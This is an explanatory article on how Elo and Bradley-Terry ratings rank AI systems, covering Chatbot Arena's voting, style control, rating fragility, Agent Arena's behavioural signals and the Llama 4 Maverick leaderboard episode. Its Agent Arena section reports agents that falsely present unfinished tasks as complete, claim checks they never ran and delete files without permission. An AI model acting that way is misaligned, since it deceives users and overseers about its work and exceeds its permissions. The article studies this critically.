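# Elo ratings of AI systems: what head-to-head scores show about absolute capability

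## How head-to-head results become a rating

An Elo rating is a number given to a competitor in a series of two-sided contests. The difference between two competitors' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Chess federations have rated players this way since 1960, and AI testers now use the same method to rank chatbots, programming agents and game-playing programs. The resulting leaderboards show how the systems perform against each other, which is not necessarily a measure of how good they are.

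The calculation uses only wins, losses and ties, and takes no account of the task. It gives each competitor one number, chosen so that the numbers together fit those results as closely as possible. What a rating shows about a system's ability therefore depends on how the calculation works, which opponents the system faced and who decided the winners.

### From chess tournaments to chatbots

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the underlying model in 1928, according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*. Zermelo wanted to compare chess players who had not all played each other equally often, and he tried his method on the New York masters' tournament of 1924. Few people adopted it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

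Arpad Elo, a physics professor, chaired the committee that the United States Chess Federation set up in 1959 to repair its rating system. The federation has used his version since 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. He explained the theory and the bookkeeping in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), where he called the system universal, for use in any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs.

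AI evaluators adopted Elo ratings because they had trouble grading chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched a leaderboard based on users' votes, explains why LMSYS, the academic group behind it, chose them. Chatbots give open-ended answers, and it is very hard to write a program that marks them, but a person can usually pick the better of two. Elo ratings also suit a field with new models every week, because not every pair has to be compared, a new model can be placed after relatively few comparisons, and all the models end up in a single order. LMSYS noted that the AI company Anthropic had already used Elo ratings in a paper on its own language models.

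### The expected score and the running update

Count a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. If R(A) and R(B) are the two ratings, the expected score of A is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The 400 is a convention that sets the size of a point. Elo used the normal, bell-shaped curve, and his published table also has 64% and 76% at about 100 and 200 points. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two versions usually produce very similar ratings.

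After a contest in which A actually scored S(A), the rating moves by

new R(A) = old R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A))

If A is rated 1600, B is rated 1500 and K is 32, A's expected score is 0.64. A gains 11.5 points if it wins, and drops 20.5 if it loses or 4.5 if it ties. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected result does.

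K controls how quickly old results lose their influence on a rating. Elo gives values of K from 10, for the settled masters on the World Chess Federation's list, to 32, for an American membership that played mostly short weekend tournaments and varied widely in strength. A schoolchild who improves every month needs a large K, or her rating will lag behind her play.

### Why AI leaderboards fit all results at once

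A language model with frozen weights does not improve from one contest to the next, so a rule that favours recent results throws away good evidence and makes the rating depend on the order of the contests.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, measured how much ratings depend on the order of results and on K. They simulated 1,000 contests between two models, then replayed the results in shuffled orders with values of K from 1 to 64. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. As its win rate approached 50%, a single pass through the results could put the weaker model on top, and a larger K made this worse. Human judgments of two models from the Dolly family split 51 to 49, and the resulting ratings showed the same instability. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 100 shuffled orders.

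A win rate of 51% corresponds to a true gap of only 7 points, but with K at 32, the measured gap between two evenly matched competitors fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 75 points. More contests do not reduce this fluctuation, because the thousandth result moves the ratings as much as the tenth did. Lowering K to 4 still leaves a standard deviation of about 26 points, and it makes a new model's rating slow to climb.

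The alternative is to treat every competitor as fixed and find the one set of ratings that best explains the whole record. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Each competitor i has a positive strength π(i), and

probability that i beats j = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength, plus any constant, so the formula for the expected score has not changed. What changes is the estimation. If w(i,j) is the number of times i beat j, the fit chooses the strengths that maximise the log-likelihood:

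sum over all ordered pairs (i, j) of w(i,j) × log[π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))]

At the maximum of the likelihood, each competitor's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number of wins. Zermelo's procedure starts from a guess, recalculates every strength from that condition and repeats. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) study faster variants of it in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. Zermelo proved that if everyone has played everyone else equally often, the order of the ratings is the order of total wins. The model is most useful when schedules are uneven, because ten wins over strong opponents should count for more than ten wins over weak ones.

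The update rule and the joint fit are both based on the log-likelihood of the results. S − E is proportional to the slope of the log-likelihood for a single contest, so each Elo update takes a small step toward ratings that make the latest result more likely, and K sets the size of the step. The joint fit finds the ratings that maximize the log-likelihood of all the results together, so the order of the contests doesn't matter and K isn't needed. Its uncertainty also shrinks as results accumulate. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of the rating gap is about 11 points after 1,000 contests and about 1 point after 100,000.

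Seven months after launching Chatbot Arena, LMSYS replaced the running Elo update with a Bradley-Terry model. It gave two reasons in its December update to *Chatbot Arena* (2023): it had the complete record of every contest, and most of its models did not change. *Arena-Rank*, the public software from the site's later operator, LMArena, also fits a Bradley-Terry model. People still call the ratings "Arena Elo", although they no longer come from the running update.

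### A prediction for a pair that never met

Suppose A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, but A and C have never met. We can estimate A's odds of beating C by multiplying A's odds against B by B's odds against C, a rule that Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. A 64% win rate is odds of about 1.78 to 1, so A's odds against C are about 3.16 to 1, or a 76% win rate. The calculation is simpler in rating points, where each 64% win rate is a lead of 100 and the two leads add up to 200.

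This is how a leaderboard can rank hundreds of systems without staging every match. The same method can also produce wrong predictions with no sign of the error in the published ratings. Suppose each pair now plays 100 contests, the first two pairs split 64 to 36 as before, and A and C split 50 to 50. The joint fit puts A 33 points above B and B 33 points above C. It then predicts 55% for A against B and for B against C, where the record is 64% in both cases, and 59% for A against C, where the record is 50%.

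### The zero point is a choice

Each prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 200 points to every competitor's rating changes no prediction. The results therefore cannot determine where the scale begins. Someone has to choose an anchor, which is a competitor's rating or an average rating that is held fixed. Elo kept 2000 as a reference point because chess players had already used it for a long time, and he remarked that other numbers would have worked as well.

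AI evaluators choose the anchor, the model whose rating is fixed in advance, more freely. *The Token Games* (2026), a benchmark in which models set each other puzzles, gives 1000 to whichever model comes first alphabetically. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of 1.8 million votes on pairs of chatbot answers, gives 1000 to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. LMSYS had listed the same version at 1153. The ratings differ because the studies used different anchors and different pools (the sets of competitors whose results against each other determine the ratings), not because the model had declined. For the same reason, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted". A percentage gap between two ratings has no meaning even within one arena.

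Ratings therefore show no progress when every model in the pool improves equally. If every company replaced its model with one 200 points stronger, the win rates and ratings would stay the same. Progress shows up only if some competitor stays unchanged. If evaluators keep running an old model with frozen weights, the newer models' lead over it grows, but that lead measures only how often they beat the old model.

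Chess administrators have faced a version of this problem for decades. Young players enter with low ratings, improve, and take points from adults whose play has not changed, so the adults' ratings sink. Elo calculated that when a player's rating is 50 points too low, each opponent finishes a game with about 7% of K fewer points than if the rating were correct, whatever the result. That is about 2 points when K is 32. He recommended several remedies, including rating the newcomers first and giving bonus points for exceptional results. All of them require an administrator to judge who is really improving, which can't be determined from the formula.

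### What the model takes for granted

The predictions hold only under certain conditions. In plain words:

1. One number describes each competitor. A chatbot that writes good code and bad verse gets a single rating, and the share of coding questions in the contests decides where it lands.

2. Skill stays stable. A joint fit treats all of a model's results as the work of the same competitor. LMSYS cautioned that companies can alter the models they host without notice, and it tries to pin exact versions for that reason.

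3. Strength is transitive: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Three programs that beat each other in a circle violate this outright.

4. Differences add up. This asks more than transitivity does, since the size of A's advantage over C has to follow from the other two advantages. The chess-model paper *CHSM8* (2026) shows how far off the sums can be. From games against one conventional engine alone, a model called Matilda rates 3009. From all 64,746 games in the study it rates 2674. Matilda stays at the top of the list either way, but *CHSM8* warns that the confidence intervals (the ranges of ratings compatible with the results) are too narrow, because one number per model cannot absorb the inconsistencies.

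5. The judge and the mix of tasks stay the same. In late 2023 LMSYS found the March version of GPT-4 rated 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the older one. But the March version had also left the site before many newer models arrived, and the voters or their questions could have changed in the meantime. The ratings could not separate these explanations, so LMSYS brought the old version back to face its successor directly.

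6. The competitors have enough links. Han and colleagues state the exact condition for a unique and finite fit: however one divides the pool into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. A model that has won all its contests fails this test. A higher rating always explains a perfect record slightly better, so the best fit runs off to infinity. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows a common fix and adds a small penalty on extreme strengths, which keeps the number finite but makes its size partly a product of the penalty.

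Real contests never meet all six conditions exactly, but a rating can still predict well when they roughly hold. Comparing predicted and observed win rates for each pair shows whether it does. LMSYS made this comparison at its launch and judged that the ratings predicted win rates "relatively well".

### Relative score and absolute capability

An Elo rating is a relative score, which means it depends on the other systems in the comparison. Absolute capability is how well a system does a task by a standard that does not change with its competitors, such as the share of problems it solves. Elo wrote that chess performances "permit of no absolute method of evaluation", but a set of questions with known answers does allow absolute evaluation. This makes it possible to calculate both kinds of score for the same two models and see how they relate.

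When two models answer the same questions independently, one beats the other on a question only if it is right and the other is wrong. If both are right or both are wrong, they tie. An evaluator can count each tie as half a win for both models or drop the ties.

| Accuracy of the two models | Better model wins | Weaker model wins | Ties | Rating gap, ties as half a win | Rating gap, ties dropped |
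|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% and 99% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3 | 402 |
| 60% and 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 35 | 70 |
| 1.5% and 1% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 97.5% | 2 | 71 |

When ties count as half a win, the gap between the two excellent models looks negligible beside the gap between the two middling ones. Dropping ties makes the gap between the excellent models look nearly six times as large, even though the models and their answers are the same in both columns.

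The two models have accuracies p = 99.9% and q = 99%. When ties count as half, the better model's expected score is ½ + (p − q)/2, which depends only on the difference in accuracy, and that is just 0.9 percentage points. When ties are dropped, the better model's odds of winning are p/(1 − p) divided by q/(1 − q). Near the top of the scale, that is almost exactly the ratio of the error rates. The weaker model errs ten times as often, so the odds are about ten to one, which is worth 400 points. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone with one question will barely notice the difference between the models, but over a million unattended transactions, one will fail 1,000 times and the other 10,000.

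The models' accuracy can't be worked out from either gap. With ties dropped, a gap of about 70 points could come from models that solve 60% and 50% of the problems, or from two that solve almost none. That gap also depends on whether the models fail independently. If the 99.9% model fails only on problems that the 99% model also fails, the weaker model never wins, and the gap without ties becomes infinite, while the gap with ties counted as half-wins stays at 3 points.

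The frequency of ties gives some information about absolute capability. Two models that are both 99% accurate tie on 98% of questions, and two that are both 50% accurate tie on half, though the models in each pair have equal ratings. This may partly explain why simple statistical treatments of ties do poorly on chatbot votes. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried two classical statistical models in which a tie becomes more likely as two competitors' strengths get closer. Both models' predictions of ties were off by more than 10%, and the fit improved greatly once each chatbot had its own tie parameters.

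*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, publishes both ratings and accuracy. It converts the answers of 29 models into 633,252 pairwise wins and losses. The argument for this conversion is that plain accuracy counts a question every model gets right as much as one only the best model gets right. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first at 1727, and Qwen3.6-35B, a model with downloadable weights, ranks fourth at 1662. A 65-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 59% for Claude against Qwen. That percentage would be the same whether both models solved nearly every maintenance problem or hardly any, so it is useful to publish accuracy alongside the ratings.

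Human votes often provide no accuracy score to report. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* let voters mark a pair of answers as an ordinary tie or as "both are bad", and the fit counts either vote as half a win for each side. A tie between two useless answers therefore affects the ratings in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones. The study also fitted ratings to the decisive votes alone, and these correlate at .999 with the main ratings, so the treatment of ties hardly affects the models' ranking in that pool. It may still affect the gaps between ratings, because correlation ignores scale and would still be .999 if dropping the ties had doubled every gap.

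## Arena: rating chatbots by users' votes

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that LMSYS launched in 2023, is now called Arena, and a company of the same name runs it. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes. It has separate leaderboards for text, images, video, search, web development and other uses. Most of them depend on people comparing two answers to a prompt and picking the better one.

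### The path of a vote

A user types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models without naming them. The user then votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names. A vote counts toward the leaderboard only if the user cast it before seeing the names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Users can also choose two models by name to compare, but those votes don't affect the ratings.

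Some users try to get around the anonymity by asking a model its name. Arena uses a language model to find and discard these conversations, which removes less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena also treats the most frequent 0.5% of prompts as over-represented and keeps only a limited number of votes on each, which removes about 10% of all votes. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous, because someone who clicks at random provides no information about the answers.

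Arena gives more weight to remaining votes on rare pairings and less to those on common ones, because new models have had little time to collect votes and retired models can't collect any more. The ratings of rarely seen models therefore depend on a few heavily weighted votes, which widens the confidence intervals.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to these weighted votes by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each contest, which Arena calls a battle, becomes a row of numbers: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The regression finds the set of coefficients, one for each model, that best predicts which side won. Arena then multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, so that they resemble chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this a "purely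 cosmetic transformation".

### Two zero points and a range of ranks

The scale's starting point can still vary after 1000 is added. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step on the live leaderboard, in which Arena shifts all the scores by the same amount so that Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, scores 1114. The example that LMArena published with its Arena-Rank software omits this step. It fits ratings to a public set of votes released in July 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, comes first with 1124.

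The two scores have different zero points, so the ten-point difference between them doesn't measure how much better Gemini 2.5 Pro is than Mixtral. On the live scale, Mixtral scores 1114, and Gemini's score is 1114 plus its lead over Mixtral. In the example, Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1061, so the leader's expected score against it is about 59%.

A model's rank on the same list can mean little. Alongside each score, Arena publishes a raw rank, which is the model's place in the list, and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above this model's. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of this model's. Among the ten models in the Arena-Rank example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a spread of first to first. OpenAI's o3 has a raw rank of fourth but a spread of second to ninth.

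### Ties and "both are bad"

"Both are bad" is the only vote in which the user compares the answers with a standard outside the pair. The rating calculation has traditionally discarded that information. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user quoted the early rating code, which scored both an ordinary tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. The later Bradley-Terry fit also splits ties evenly, according to Huang and colleagues.

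Suppose two models meet 1,000 times. Each wins 300 battles, 100 end in ordinary ties, and users call both answers bad in the other 300. A year later, two new models meet 1,000 times. Each again wins 300, but 390 battles end in ordinary ties and users call both answers bad in only 10. The rating gap is zero in both years, so the ratings don't show that the share of battles in which users called both answers bad fell from 30% to 1%.

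The user on Hugging Face suggested counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence against both models. In the Bradley-Terry model, this would add an imaginary competitor, the acceptable answer, and the models' lead over it would grow as fewer of their answers failed. The measure would be imperfect because users may expect more each year or bring harder prompts, which would make the imaginary competitor harder to beat. But publishing the share of "both are bad" votes beside each rating would require no new statistical model and would give readers some idea of how often the answers were useful.

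Ordinary draws are also a problem, because the fit treats them as evidence that two models are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of Arena votes covering text, search and images, in which 30% to 40% of battles were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved the predictions, even though the test still included draws. With the running Elo update on search battles, accuracy in predicting a win, loss or draw rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help.

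Draws probably depend more on the prompt than on the models. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Only the tenth of battles with the widest gaps had fewer draws than the rest, by 4% to 11%. Yet a draw on an easy question such as "What is the capital of France?" still pulls the ratings of a strong model and a weak one closer together.

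### How the measure changes

A model's score can change even if the model doesn't, because Arena keeps revising which votes count and how. In July 2025 it revised its filters and its weights. In October 2025 it narrowed its coding category by removing prompts that only looked like code, and it applied the new rule to old votes too.

In November 2025 Arena introduced a leaderboard for expert prompts. It already had one for hard prompts, but about a third of all prompts qualified as hard. The expert leaderboard uses only the 5.5% that show the most specialised reasoning, and Arena reports that these separate the models more sharply. The same two models can therefore be 30 points apart on one leaderboard and 60 on the other. The wider gap means that voters agreed more often about which answer was better on those prompts, not that either model has improved.

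The largest recent revision came on May 12, 2026. Since March, Arena had been interrupting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats and turning them into battles between two randomly chosen models. In May it began to count those votes. They come with earlier conversation attached, and they involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena also found two biases in them:

- Users favoured the answer on the left.
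- Models did better when the same company had made the model that wrote the earlier turns.

To correct both biases, Arena added a term for each to the regression. If left-hand answers win more often than the models' strengths explain, the regression attributes the extra wins to position rather than to the models. Arena warned that scores would shift slightly as it added the older votes.

These new votes contain no ties, because Arena discards the battle if the user skips the vote. A growing share of votes that pick a winner could widen the gaps between ratings even if the models and users stayed the same, just as dropping ties widens the gap between two models on a fixed set of questions. The new votes also don't record when a user thinks both answers are bad.

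Since July 30, 2026, some of Arena's scores, called AutoEval scores, have come from reward models instead of votes on the rated model. Reward models are AI systems trained on past votes to predict which answers users will prefer. Arena uses them to rate a new model while real votes accumulate (*Product Changelog*, 2026).

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* reports a related test in which eight AI judges put Arena's models in nearly the same order as human voters did, but their ratings were off by an average of 28 to 63 points, depending on the judge. Accounting for how strongly the judge preferred an answer reduced the average error to about 18 points. That is still enough to reorder the top of the Arena-Rank example, where six models are within 13 points of each other.

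Arena scores are therefore safest to compare when they come from the same leaderboard on the same day. The gap between a score from early 2025 and one from late 2026 reflects both the difference between the models and every revision made in between.

### Style control

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above larger models that many people found more capable, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. That August, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and removes that effect from the ratings.

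Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. They measured four features of each answer: its length, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For every battle they calculated the difference between the two answers on each feature and added these differences to the regression:

probability that left beats right = σ(β(left) − β(right) + γ(1)z(1) + … + γ(4)z(4))

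Here σ is the S-shaped curve that turns a rating gap into a probability, and the β values are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference in one style feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The regression estimates the β and γ values together.

Style control divides the difference in length by the total length of the two answers. An answer of 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) against one of 500 gives a difference of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. Suppose a difference of 1 added 100 rating points. An answer of 600 tokens would then have a 50-point advantage over one of 200, and would win 57% of the time if the two models were otherwise equal. Without style control, those points would be included in the rating of the model that writes longer answers.

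Length mattered far more than any of the formatting features. Controlling for all four moved GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B substantially. On the hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. The votes were the same as before, so the original ranking had depended considerably on presentation.

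The adjusted ratings don't necessarily measure substance alone. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer, and it can also make the answer better. The regression can't separate votes for the length from votes for the explanation, so it may lower the rating of a model that deserved those votes. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials to address it. The adjustment can also leave out features that affect votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer, because Arena suspected that cheerfulness wins votes too. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, and went back to unadjusted ratings there by default.

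The unadjusted rating predicts how often users will prefer a model's actual answers to another model's. The adjusted rating estimates how often they would prefer them if both models wrote at the same length and in the same format. This is closer to a measure of capability, but it depends on more assumptions.

### How stable the ratings are

Votes are noisy, and several groups have tested how much the ratings depend on the method of calculation or on a few votes. Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging Elo ratings over many shuffled orders of the votes. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) calculated Elo ratings twice from the same votes, averaging over 10,000 shuffles each time, and some models still ranked differently in the two runs.

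Daynauth and colleagues also compared Elo and the Bradley-Terry model with two other methods. Glicko extends Elo by giving each competitor a second number, which measures how uncertain its rating is. The Markov chain method ranks models by simulating walkers that move from one model to another, usually to the winner of a match.

The study used two collections of votes. The Arena collection had 244,978 battles among 57 models, but the number per model varied widely. One model appeared in 954 battles and another in 30,416. The SLAM collection had 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, and each model appeared in 501 to 529 of them.

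| Method | Orderings preserved, Arena | Orderings preserved, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

For the orderings, they took every set of three models in which A won most of its battles with B and B won most of its battles with C, and checked whether the final ranking put them in the order A, B, C. No method could score 100% if the votes contained circles, in which C also won most of its battles with A. For the prediction score, they fitted the ratings to three quarters of the votes and predicted how many battles each model would win in the rest. Predicting 60 wins for a model that won 50 scores 0.91, so a score of 0.90 means that the predicted totals were close, not that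 the method predicted nine votes out of ten.

Individual votes are much harder to predict. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that updates after each vote correctly predicted the winner in 61% of decisive text battles and 70% of decisive image battles.

The Bradley-Terry model preserved the most orderings, but its predictions were less accurate on the uneven Arena data. It overestimated the strength of GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven collections and the Bradley-Terry model for small, balanced ones. Elo made the best predictions on the Arena data, but they advise against it because its results vary so much with K and the order of the votes.

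Arena's July 2025 reweighting addresses the same imbalance but may not correct it. Daynauth and colleagues tried a weighted regression, and it made almost no difference. On the balanced SLAM data, all four methods predicted about equally well, which suggests that the schedule of battles matters more than the choice of formula.

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Because testing every subset of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models and removed the votes that contributed most. They then refitted all the ratings to confirm that the order had changed, so every reversal the method finds is real, though it can miss some fragile rankings.

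In a historical set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes (about 0.003%) was enough to change which model ranked first. Two versions of GPT-4 ranked first and second. The second-placed version had lost one battle to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Removing those two losses moved it into first place. Upsets like these affect a rating more than expected results do.

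The other Arena leaderboards were only slightly less fragile. 28 of 29,845 votes were enough to change the leader for image understanding, 18 of 10,501 for web development and 61 of 24,469 for search. On MT-bench, where expert annotators compared six models on 80 carefully written questions, it took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions may explain the difference. The size of the leader's margin also matters, since they found that close pairs are the easiest to reverse.

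This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes after seeing their effect. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Fragility by itself also does not show that the votes are bad. In their data on professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, even though basketball games have undisputed winners. The result mostly undermines headlines about which model is number one. Two models that change places when two votes are removed have nearly equal ratings, and a rank spread would usually show them as tied. However, Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where the confidence intervals indicated a single leader, but removing a small fraction of the votes ended its sole lead.

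Users can also vote dishonestly, and companies can test many private versions of a model before choosing one to publish. Confidence intervals don't reflect either problem.

### The case for votes

Despite these weaknesses, voting has some advantages over a fixed exam. It works for prompts with no answer key, such as requests for poems and film recommendations, which Huang and colleagues list among the most common topics on Arena. The people who judge the answers also wrote the prompts, so they know what they wanted. And because new prompts arrive every day, developers can't train a model on the whole test in advance.

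Comparing two answers can also be more reliable than grading each one separately. If a judge's grades contain random errors with standard deviation s, the difference between two grades has an error of about 1.4 × s, because it contains both errors. A direct comparison involves only one judgement, so it is more reliable whenever its error is below 1.4 × s. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in an AI judge and reports that grades were 4.5 times as noisy as comparisons.

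That figure applies to one AI judge, and human voters may differ. The practical benefit of comparisons in the same study was also modest. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on comparison results, and it won 51.2% of its contests on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, while a version trained on separate grades won 49.0%. The grades came from a different AI judge, so the gap may not be due to the comparisons alone.

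### What preference shows about correctness

Reducing noise in the votes doesn't make them correct, since a thousand voters can prefer the same answer and all be wrong about the facts. This is a particular problem for factual questions, which people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. If one model gives the right date in a plain sentence and the other gives the wrong date in a confident, well-organised paragraph, a user who doesn't check will probably vote for the wrong answer. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, which found that a single Elo score gives too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual correctness.

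Draws add to the problem. Objective prompts produce more draws than average, and the most subjective prompts produce more decisive votes. Decisive votes separate one model from another, so the ratings depend somewhat more on taste than the mix of prompts would suggest. Relying on taste is a serious defect when rating answers about drug doses, but not when rating poems, where the reader's preference is most of what there is to measure.

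Arena began to measure the difference directly in July 2026, when it introduced a factuality setting for its text and search leaderboards. Arena counts a claim as factual if credible online sources confirm it (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). It labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. It then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to a mixture of factuality labels and ordinary votes, with a default weight of 25% on factuality.

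With this weight, a popular model that is moderately less accurate than its rivals could still come first, although Arena expects that models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". Suppose both kinds of label covered the same battles between two models. A model with a 50-point lead in the votes would have an expected score of 57% on preference. If it trailed by 150 points on factuality, its expected score there would be only 30%, but the weighted average would still be about 50%. The mixture would keep a popular model that is often wrong out of first place.

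The factuality setting was also off by default when Arena introduced it, so anyone who opened the leaderboard without turning it on saw ratings based on preference. Those ratings are good evidence that people like a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are true, especially when readers can't check them.

### From votes to behaviour

On June 4, 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Users bring their own work, and in one week they set the agents about 160,000 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%. The leaderboard does not use votes between two answers. A session can run for hundreds of steps, so few users would have the patience to read two complete ones side by side and choose between them.

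Arena (2026) instead assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The first version of the leaderboard used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

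Random assignment matters because users who choose their own model may also bring different tasks. If chance decides who gets which model, a lasting difference in outcomes must come from the models. For each signal, Arena calculates

net improvement = average outcome with this model − average outcome across the pool, with each model counted equally

and then averages the results over the five signals.

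Some of these signals are closer to absolute capability than a vote is, because whether a command failed doesn't depend on what another agent did with the same task. But the published score is still relative, because Arena subtracts the average of the pool. Suppose a model calls a nonexistent tool in 2% of its tasks and the pool average is 5%, so its net improvement is 3 percentage points. If better models enter and the average falls to 2%, its net improvement drops to zero, although it makes as many mistakes as before. Publishing the model's own error rate as well would avoid this confusion.

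The definitions have also changed quickly. The original signal for corrections measured only what happened after a user complained, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to earn it. On September 30, 2026, Arena changed the signal to include every turn that it could judge. The signal for failed commands had the same flaw, and on October 12 Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command. Arena reported that many models' scores shifted as a result. Arena revised the signals again on November 18.

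User approval is a weak measure of success here too. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may press the approve button, and the session then counts as a success. In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which measures this kind of behaviour across 90,000 sessions with 27 models. Newer generations of models did better, but even the leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

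## Private test versions and manipulated votes on Arena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, in early April 2025. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in *llama 4*, included a second-place rating of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. But the rating was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download.

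Several testers noticed that Maverick did worse elsewhere than its Arena rank suggested. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model had been customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

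Style control had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, but it didn't cover emoticons or a cheerful tone.

Tests with known answers suggest that the released model was good but not second-best. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it 49 points on an index of seven benchmarks, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which uses a different index, places it 15th of the 101 models tracked when it was released. It is now 160th of 248, although its weights haven't changed.

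The rating of 1417 may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but it misled readers, who took it as a rating of the model they could download.

### How common private testing was

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under invented names. At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) argued that a few companies were using this to gain an unfair advantage. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. The study combined records of about 2 million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 companies and labs.

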